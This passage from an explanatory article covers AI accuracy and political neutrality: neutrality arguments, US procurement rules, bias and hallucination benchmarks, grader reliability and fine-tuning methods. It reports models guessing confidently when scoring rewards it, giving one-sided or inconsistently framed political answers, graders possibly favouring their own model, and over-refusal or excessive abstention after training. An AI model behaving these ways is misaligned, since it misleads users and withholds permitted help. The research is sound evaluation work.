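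A developer can't fix this by adding a constant correction for each language, because almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. A developer also can't determine from the results what to aim for, because a different midpoint in Arabic might be an error or might reflect where Arabic speakers disagree.

### Is neutrality possible?

Some researchers think no target can deliver full neutrality. Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model can't discuss a political topic without taking some kind of position, and that staying silent also favors a side. They add that neutrality is often impossible even to evaluate. There are practical obstacles too, since the training data may be biased, and so may the people whose judgments guide post-training.

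The argument has older roots in political philosophy. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarizes John Rawls's distinction between neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. Rawls thought that neutral effects were impossible and that trying to achieve them was futile. For example, a chatbot might apply the same rules to both sides of the minimum-wage debate, and its developer might not want to help either side, but some users would still come away more sympathetic to one of them.

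The usual reply is that neutrality can be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued. Fisher and colleagues accept this and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to single answers, such as refusing or presenting several reasonable views. Others apply to a whole system, such as being transparent about how it works, or to the market, where users could choose among models with different outlooks. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that Fisher and colleagues tested nine models on 7,314 political queries and found trade-offs. Refusal scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Presenting several views was fair but risked giving users too much information.

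The argument that neutrality is impossible is persuasive against any company that claims perfect neutrality. It is not a reason to stop trying, because one version of a model can still be more even-handed than another. The argument is also weaker against equal treatment as a goal than against equal effects. A developer can check whether a model gives equal care to matched requests from opposing sides, but it has little control over which side the answers help.

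In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality in a way that people can test. They split people by their position on a single issue, not by party, and ask how much each side approves of an answer. The two approval scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each range from 0 to 1. They first rule out any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap between the scores, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

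The first step matters because a response that both sides dislike can still get equal approval from them. Suppose a refusal scores 0.2 with both sides and a balanced answer scores 0.7 with both. Each has a gap of zero, but only the balanced answer passes the first step.

Stray and colleagues tried this on 20 divisive US issues, with 7,434 American participants. Their balanced answers had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, much like OpenAI's example on taxes. These were the neutral answer more often than any other kind, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. People preferred answers that argued for their own side, but their approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower. This is encouraging for developers, since Fisher and colleagues had noted that people prefer models that reinforce their views.

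Approval is a poor test of accuracy, however, because both sides might like a wrong answer, and one side might dislike an answer because it is right. Stray and colleagues therefore chose questions about values, such as whether people favor carbon taxes, and left out factual ones, such as whether climate change is occurring. Their definition could help judge answers about whether to raise the minimum wage, but not about whether raising it eliminates jobs.

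Anthropic also concedes that its approach to Claude's ethics in general is "not fully neutral" between ethical and philosophical positions. Where neutrality isn't possible, it aims for value judgments that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with.

### What US agencies ask of vendors

The budget office had to turn the executive order's two principles into contract terms for agencies. Vought's memo does this mostly through requests for information. It sets no passing score for neutrality and doesn't specify how vendors should classify a disputed question.

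The memo took effect on December 11, 2025. From then on, agencies had to include the two principles in any new request or order for a language model. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending them. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office renews it. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules there too.

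An agency that needs more than the basic documents can ask about system prompts, filters and training for accuracy. Vought is particularly interested in system prompt instructions for handling information that is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Agencies can also request the methods and results of bias tests, such as paired prompts, which are matched requests from opposing political sides. They can ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with foreign regulations.

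Agencies should make payment conditional on meeting the principles' key requirements, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

In May 2026, the US Department of Energy told its contracting officers to apply the memo by adding a standard clause to new contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The department left out its management and operating contracts, which cover most of its national laboratories, because it found the policy hard to apply to research. Under the clause, contractors must describe their system prompts on request, test for bias with paired prompts where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. They must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality, and fix systematic bias at their own expense.

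The Energy Department also changed the meaning of neutrality. The executive order forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments. Under the department's clause, a system must "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, whatever the developer intended. A political lean that came from the training data would therefore violate the clause. Read literally, the clause might also prohibit a series of accurate answers that embarrassed one party. It requires factual answers too, but doesn't specify which requirement takes priority when the two conflict.

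### Customers with other targets

Companies that use a model through an API can choose a different target. Anthropic says these customers can turn off the default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. In OpenAI's example, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it.

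OpenAI acknowledges that the user in this example may not know about the instruction. It generally allows such customization, though its usage policies forbid some forms of deliberate deception. It is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it doesn't want outside companies' changes to introduce bias that could keep users from forming informed opinions. The executive order's principle allows a built-in partisan judgment only if the user asked for it or can readily see it, so a federal agency might not be able to use the same affirmative-action bot that OpenAI might let a private company offer.

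## Measuring accuracy and neutrality

Before changing a model, a developer needs to know how far it is from the chosen targets. Factual questions have an answer key, so the main difficulty is deciding how to score "I don't know". Political questions about values have no answer key, so testers usually rely on a grader model, which scores another model's answers against written criteria.

### Short answers and long ones

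SimpleQA, the test on which o4-mini guessed so often, contains 4,326 questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. A grader model marks the answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, describes it as a check on whether models "know what they know". OpenAI kept the questions short because a long answer can contain dozens of factual claims.

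Most answers people read are longer than that. To score one, a tester can split it into claims and check each of them. An answer about the minimum wage might give the current federal rate, the year it took effect and the result of a study. If the rate and year are correct but the study doesn't exist, two of the three claims are right. But the tester has to decide what counts as a claim and how to treat vague ones, and a model can improve its score by making fewer and safer claims. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues avoid having to count claims by treating any answer with at least one falsehood as an error.

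The tester also needs to know the correct answers. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked 29 models about the life of its creator, who could check their answers from memory. It also tested whether grader models could find the errors automatically. The graders reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean finding every known error without any false alarms. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one person's biography. Grader models also make mistakes on long answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that they sometimes accept wrong solutions even in mathematics.

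### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that under this scoring, a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

This holds whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. An abstention always earns zero, and at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. So abstaining is never the best choice, even when the model gives its best guess only a 1% chance of being right.

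Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, to find out how common this scoring is. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there guessing might score better. On its ten-point scale, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

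Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, reports calibration as well as accuracy. But calibration doesn't measure hallucination either, since a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks should change their scoring, because adding another hallucination test would not solve the problem. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by scores on these benchmarks, and a model that abstains more would still score worse on most of them.

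### Announcing the cost of an error

Their proposal is to tell the model, as part of each question, how much a wrong answer costs. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. At *t* = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, since its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, while a model that is 80% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

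Here is what the 60% model should do at each threshold that Kalai and colleagues tested:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The tester can get the same behavior by awarding *t* points for an abstention and nothing for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

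Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams, and some AI developers already use them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts one point for each error. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, the model has no information about whether the tester wants a best guess or near-certainty. Announcing it also lets the tester see whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty increases.

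### The SimpleQA experiments

Kalai and colleagues tried this with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers the same question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if they don't, it abstains. The researchers first tested the method on SimpleQA without announcing a scoring rule. The share of wrong answers in the table below is approximate and calculated from the two published scores.

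| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Correct minus wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. But accuracy also fell for all four, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

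The researchers then told the models how their answers would be scored. With a one-point penalty, the method raised every model's score. With no penalty, the researchers told the models always to answer, and changed the method so that each model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Accuracy rose by one or two points. A developer who announced the scoring would therefore have had a reason to adopt the method with or without the penalty.

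The models were also overconfident when the penalties were announced. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four had negative average scores without the method, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Telling models the scoring rule can change which one is more accurate. In a separate run with no announced rule, o4-mini, the older model, again had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%) because it guessed more often. When the researchers told both models that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

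These experiments show that announced penalties would favor one method for reducing hallucinations. They don't show whether adopting the scoring would make models hallucinate less in ordinary use, because that depends on what happens when developers train models to score well under it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. Their three grades also don't account for a hedged answer such as "probably in autumn", which might be the most useful response to a question about a birthday.

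### Anthropic's paired prompts

A tester using paired prompts might ask a model to argue for a higher minimum wage, ask it separately to argue against one, and compare the two answers. Anthropic does this with 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics in US politics with nine types of task for each. The tasks include writing persuasive essays, evaluating evidence and telling funny stories.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main grader. According to *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical guide to the test, the grader sees both answers in a pair and chooses whether one is better or both are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 50%. The grader judges helpfulness based on the task, considering evidence and persuasiveness for an argument and creativity for a story.

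In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Two further criteria, refusal and acknowledgment of opposing views, apply to each answer by itself. Anthropic found refusal rates from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Those two models had nearly the same even-handedness score, because a model can be even-handed by adding caveats to both sides or to neither. A high even-handedness score doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two equally persuasive essays could both be misleading.

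The 2025 scores aren't a controlled comparison of models, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt included instructions on even-handedness, and Anthropic has found that such prompts can noticeably affect the results.

### OpenAI's neutral and charged questions

People's questions about politics aren't always as calm as Anthropic's prompts, so OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The versions range from liberal and emotionally charged to neutral to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes the country as "being invaded".

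The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on each of the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's definition, then gives an overall score. The rubric is strict enough that even OpenAI's reference answers score above zero. At worst, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 respectively, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

The models showed little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions, but moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. Most often, the biased models presented opinions as their own, covered one side more fully, or amplified the user's slant. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

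The grader scores one answer at a time, so it could miss differences that only a comparison would reveal. An essay for a higher minimum wage might look fine on its own, even if the same model wrote a weaker essay against the increase. Anthropic's test could detect that difference, but it would be less likely to detect a model that echoes angry users on both sides equally.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about subjects like recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often answers to political questions are biased. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how few questions are politically slanted. The evaluation excludes behavior tied to web search.

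### Matched subjects and lower scores

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for subtler differences. Its benchmark, Polarized Contrastive Pairs, matches 50 subjects associated with the left with 50 associated with the right, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. The researchers ask a model to describe each subject as good, then separately as bad, right and wrong, using five wordings for each request, which produces 1,000 pairs of answers.

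GPT-5.5 gave a ten-part list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of certain laws and movements. Neither answer takes a political position, and a reader can see the difference only by comparing them.

One grader compares the two answers for differences in framing, using a list of 38 techniques, such as hedging one side's claims more heavily or attributing one side's failures to circumstances. It gives each pair 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent bias. Another grader scores each answer separately for helpfulness, also from 0 to 2. The researchers convert both results to percentages, where higher is better. They need both scores because a model could keep its framing consistent by hedging everything, or be helpful by adopting whatever slant the user asks for.

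They also ran Anthropic's paired-prompt test on five of the models:

| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

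Much of the gap between 90% and 39% comes from the different scoring scales. In Anthropic's test, a pair passes if the two answers are about equally helpful, even if their tone differs a little. On the framing scale, a model with slight bias in every pair would score 50%, so Claude's 39.3% doesn't mean that about 61% of its pairs were seriously biased.

The wording of the requests also affects the scores, mostly for helpfulness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 90% for helpfulness when Phan and colleagues asked it to argue a position or supply evidence, as many of Anthropic's prompts do. It scored only about 39% when they asked it to "tell me how good" or how bad something is. The grader counts a balanced list of pros and cons as a failure to do what the user asked, though a developer that wants its model to avoid volunteering opinions might consider the same answer correct. Wording doesn't explain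 the low framing scores, since Claude's framing score was still only 43% to 45% on requests for arguments and evidence.

The choice of subjects may explain more of that. Anthropic's pairs take opposite positions on the same issue, while Phan and colleagues compare different people, institutions and ideas. Some of their pairs aren't close equivalents, such as systemic racism and rugged individualism, or empathy and logic. A fair and accurate writer would find it much easier to defend rugged individualism than systemic racism, so a perfect score on this benchmark isn't necessarily desirable. The different treatment of Islam and Christianity is harder to excuse, since the user made the same request about both religions.

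A single score would mislead because a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had the highest framing score of the Claude models tested, at 48.6%, but its helpfulness score was only 24.4%. Newer versions don't always score higher. GPT-5 averaged 64.7% across the two measures, compared with 57.2% for GPT-5.5.

### What political quizzes miss

For years, researchers have also given models political quizzes designed for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements. Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers produce an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10.

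The quiz's scoring formula is secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed it by submitting answers and observing the scores. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social statement moves the social score by only 0.47 points. A few unstable answers about economics can therefore noticeably change a model's economic score.

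Models' answers are often unstable. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that the wording of the prompt significantly affected scores, but settings such as how randomly a model picks its words probably didn't. It also cites earlier work in which models gave different answers when researchers paraphrased the statements or let the models answer freely. Language can also create gaps in the data. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), models almost always gave a usable answer in English but often failed to in Persian.

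OpenAI objects that multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of how people use chatbots. Such questions can't detect whether a chatbot cites evidence selectively or writes a weaker essay for one side.

Researchers who use the quiz have practical reasons. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) collected millions of responses, and open-ended answers would have taken far too much computing power. It also cites David Rozado's 2024 finding that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires, which makes the lean unlikely to come from the quirks of one quiz.

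Quizzes also don't need a grader model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used the Political Compass Test for this reason when checking whether fine-tuning had shifted a model's politics. The researchers presented the answer options in both orders, averaged the results and had the quiz's own website score them. The best use of a quiz is probably this kind of comparison, with the same questions and format before and after a change. Even then, fine-tuning might change how a model responds to multiple-choice questions as well as its politics.

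### A dispute over short answers

A strict length limit can force a choice in much the same way as a quiz. In 2026, the Washington Post asked chatbots political questions and told them to answer in no more than 30 words, at a 9th-grade reading level. It reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, repeated the test with fewer restrictions. These are the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

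| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's results | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer new territories for resources. Removing such questions makes the test a fairer measure of current disputes, but the drop from 34.0% to 15.8% reflects different questions rather than different behavior.

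The lean persisted even under these conditions. When stronger models regraded the answers for subtler slant, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's responses showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's answers gave right-leaning arguments real consideration but tended to favor the left.

A question's format can determine whether a model looks balanced, as Tam argued about surveys. Open-ended tests matter more for a chatbot that mainly explains issues. Quizzes become more relevant if people ask the model to make decisions for them.

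### How reliable are the graders?

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models score a sample of the same answers. The grader agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 94% of the time with Claude Opus 4.1 and 92% of the time with GPT-5. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

These percentages overstate how well the graders agree, because most of the pairs were even-handed. Two graders that approved nearly everything would agree most of the time, even without reading the answers. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it calls moderate agreement. Given that the two models agreed 92% of the time, this kappa implies that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance. Anthropic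 argues that the human figure is a better comparison, but it gives no kappa for the humans.

The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes approved pairs in which one answer called the issue complex without doing what the user asked, or in which one side got a clearer or better-supported argument. Claude marked such pairs as uneven, so Llama's 66% score depends partly on which grader Anthropic chose.

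More agreement between graders wouldn't prove that they are right, because models trained on similar text may miss the same slant. People may disagree because their politics differ. That disagreement is useful to a developer that wants both sides to consider its model fair, but a single grader model's scores don't show it.

Developers that grade their own models face another problem, because a grader might favor answers written in its own style. Anthropic's results show no obvious favoritism, since its Claude grader put Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of Claude. Phan and colleagues had four models grade answers to their benchmark. The GPT-5.5 grader gave GPT-5.5 the highest average of the six commercial models compared, and the DeepSeek grader put DeepSeek first, but the Claude and Gemini graders each scored a competitor higher than their own model. The leads were small, so this is weak evidence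 of self-preference, but it shows that the ranking of closely matched models can depend on the grader.

A company also influences the result before grading begins, by choosing the topics, the criteria and the passing score. Anthropic says it aimed for a "happy medium" between a test that misses subtle bias and one that almost no model could pass. That is a reasonable choice, but a stricter test would have given every model a lower score, including Anthropic's own.

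Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test. When Phan and colleagues did so, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, while Anthropic had reported 95%. A different grader or system prompt could explain the gap. Small differences between models' scores therefore mean little unless the same tester ran all the models under the same conditions.

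## Fine-tuning on example answers

Once a developer has measured how far a model is from its targets, the most direct way to change it is to collect better answers and train the model to imitate them. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a question with an answer, which the software splits into *T* short pieces of text. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a number called the loss:

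loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *P*(piece *t*, given the question and all earlier pieces)

The loss falls as the model gives the example answer a higher probability, regardless of whether the answer is true or the model had any basis for it. If an example gives the birthday of someone the model has never read about, training still pushes the model to produce that date.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Researchers had suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. To find out which facts the model already had, they used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each question, such as "Where is Paris located?" They classed the 36% of facts with no correct answers as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets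 of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When the researchers stopped training at the point of peak accuracy on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered new questions less accurately. A simple formula fitted the results well:

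accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. The formula predicts about 44% accuracy for a model that has fully learned a dataset of known facts and about 29% for one that has fully learned a dataset of unknown facts.

Much of the lost accuracy was on facts the model used to get right. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from about 96% at the early stopping point to 56% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

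Fine-tuning therefore seems better at bringing out knowledge the model already has than at adding new knowledge. The most useful examples were facts that the model got right only sometimes. Training on those gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took such findings into account when it fine-tuned Llama 3 and kept the examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

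### Guessing and forgetting

A model that can't work out the answer to a training question can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this a "blind guess". They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to giving B and C equal probability. In ordinary training data, unfamiliar questions come with confident, specific answers, so the model's blind guesses are also confident and specific.

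*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, that new facts interfere with old ones. The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the main experiment, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

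They then taught the model the countries of many invented places. Some had names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes reduced it by at most 4. In a test with 10,000 places, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. The model represents similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Consistent with this, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

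Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of answering can't easily explain the difference between names and codes. But a model might learn to guess about codes without guessing about cities, because the two look different. The researchers also measured only facts the model had known well. They explain why a model loses knowledge, while Kang and colleagues explain what a model does when it never had the knowledge. The same training data could cause both problems.

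Forgetting is fairly easy to reduce. One method, self-distillation, saves a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output probabilities drift from the copy's. This cut the 15-point drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Another method updates only the model's attention layers, which move information between parts of the text. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept nearly all of the old ones. Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with example answers, but neither teaches a model to admit that it doesn't know something.

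### Relabeling answers as "I don't know"

If a model's blind guess copies the answers to unfamiliar training questions, a developer can change those answers. The usual remedy has four steps:

1. Ask the model each training question many times.
2. Mark the questions that it never answers correctly.
3. Replace the example answers to those questions with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the new dataset.

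*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind. Its main version asks the model each question only once, keeps the correct answer in the example, and adds "I am sure" if the model got it right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. Another version asks each question ten times and adds "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers. Later researchers often use the name R-Tuning for the version that replaces the correct answer, as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does. The advantage of replacing the answer is that the model no longer trains on facts it doesn't know.

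"I don't know" labels have to match the model's knowledge. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one model with these labels on unfamiliar trivia questions and another with the same number of labels placed at random. The first model abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Even well-placed labels can make a model abstain too much. Suppose a developer asks a model five questions, ten times each:

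| Question | Correct answers out of 10 | Label if the rule is "never right" | Chance that a single attempt would mark it unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Keep the answer | 0% |
| B | 7 | Keep the answer | 30% |
| C | 4 | Keep the answer | 60% |
| D | 0 | "I don't know" | 100% |
| E | 0 | "I don't know" | 100% |

With ten attempts, two of the five examples become "I don't know". With a single attempt, the expected number rises to 2.9, because the model can miss B or C by chance.

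Suppose that C, D and E are all about obscure people, and the model can't predict which of them it can answer. Two of the three examples are labeled "I don't know", so training pushes the model toward giving that answer a probability of about two-thirds on all similar questions. If the product always shows the most likely answer, the model will abstain on all of them, including some it would have answered correctly.

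Gekhman and colleagues measured this trade-off on a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown. Before relabeling, the model answered every test question and got 43% right. Afterwards, it answered only 58.7% of them and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, while correct answers fell from 43 to about 36. Many users would accept losing those correct answers to avoid so many wrong ones.

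Weaker models can do worse, because more of their training answers become "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues changed the training answer to "I don't know" for every medical exam question that a small IBM model got wrong. After fine-tuning, about 60% of the model's answers were "I don't know". Reinforcement learning then cut abstentions to 8% but left the model about as accurate as at the start. On mathematics problems, the same two-stage training cut correct answers from 46% to 21%. These figures are rough, because the test sets had only around 100 questions. Jha and colleagues suggest limiting "I don't know" to 20–30% of the examples.

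### Preference pairs ranked by accuracy

A developer can compare two partly right answers instead of marking each one right or wrong. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Meta used on Llama 3.1, raises the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-8B's own answers to build pairs that differed in factual accuracy. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a second model used web pages to work out the share of correct claims in each. The researchers then paired the two answers with the largest gap in accuracy, provided that their lengths differed by less than 10%. Without this limit, the model might have learned to write shorter answers instead of more accurate ones.

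They also tried plain fine-tuning on the most accurate of the eight answers, and reinforcement learning with the same accuracy score as the reward:

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the best answer | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| DPO on pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, same score | 40.6% | 42.3% |

DPO helped more than plain fine-tuning because it also used the bad answers, but both methods trained the model on the best of eight answers, which can still contain false claims. If 70% of the preferred answer's claims are correct, compared with 40% of the rejected answer's, training also makes the preferred answer's false claims more likely. The pairs also come from the model as it was before training, so they can't correct new mistakes that appear as it changes, whereas reinforcement learning scores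 new answers throughout training.

Reinforcement learning with this score produced the larger gain, but it also reduced the model's result on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2. DPO reduced it only to 53.0.

### Examples with a political slant

A developer that wants even-handed answers may not have even-handed examples, since the people or models that write them can be slanted. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn from slanted examples without adopting the slant. Before each request, they put a label describing the perspective from which someone would judge the answer. After training, they asked for a perspective that never appeared in the data.

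The researchers generated 3,240 pairs of political prompts, each with one progressive and one conservative request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example answers under four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Under the progressive profiles, progressive requests got strong answers and conservative requests got weak ones, and the conservative profiles did the reverse. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a small Llama model on these answers, one with the correct labels, one with no labels, and one with shuffled labels that didn't match the answers. They tested the models on Anthropic's 1,350 paired prompts, using the label "UNBIASED" for the model trained with correct labels.

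| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Not fine-tuned, same "UNBIASED" instruction | 82.0% |

The shuffled labels made no difference, so the improvement came from matching each label to its answer, not from the extra text. With correct labels, the model could learn to connect the slant with the label instead of slanting every answer.

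But the model that had never seen the slanted examples was by far the most even-handed, though it refused more often. Correct labels undid a little under half of the damage from the examples. The method might help a developer that can't avoid slanted data, but it gives no reason to train an already fairly balanced model on such data. Harris and colleagues caution that their grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, comes from the same family as the model that wrote the examples and might favor its style.

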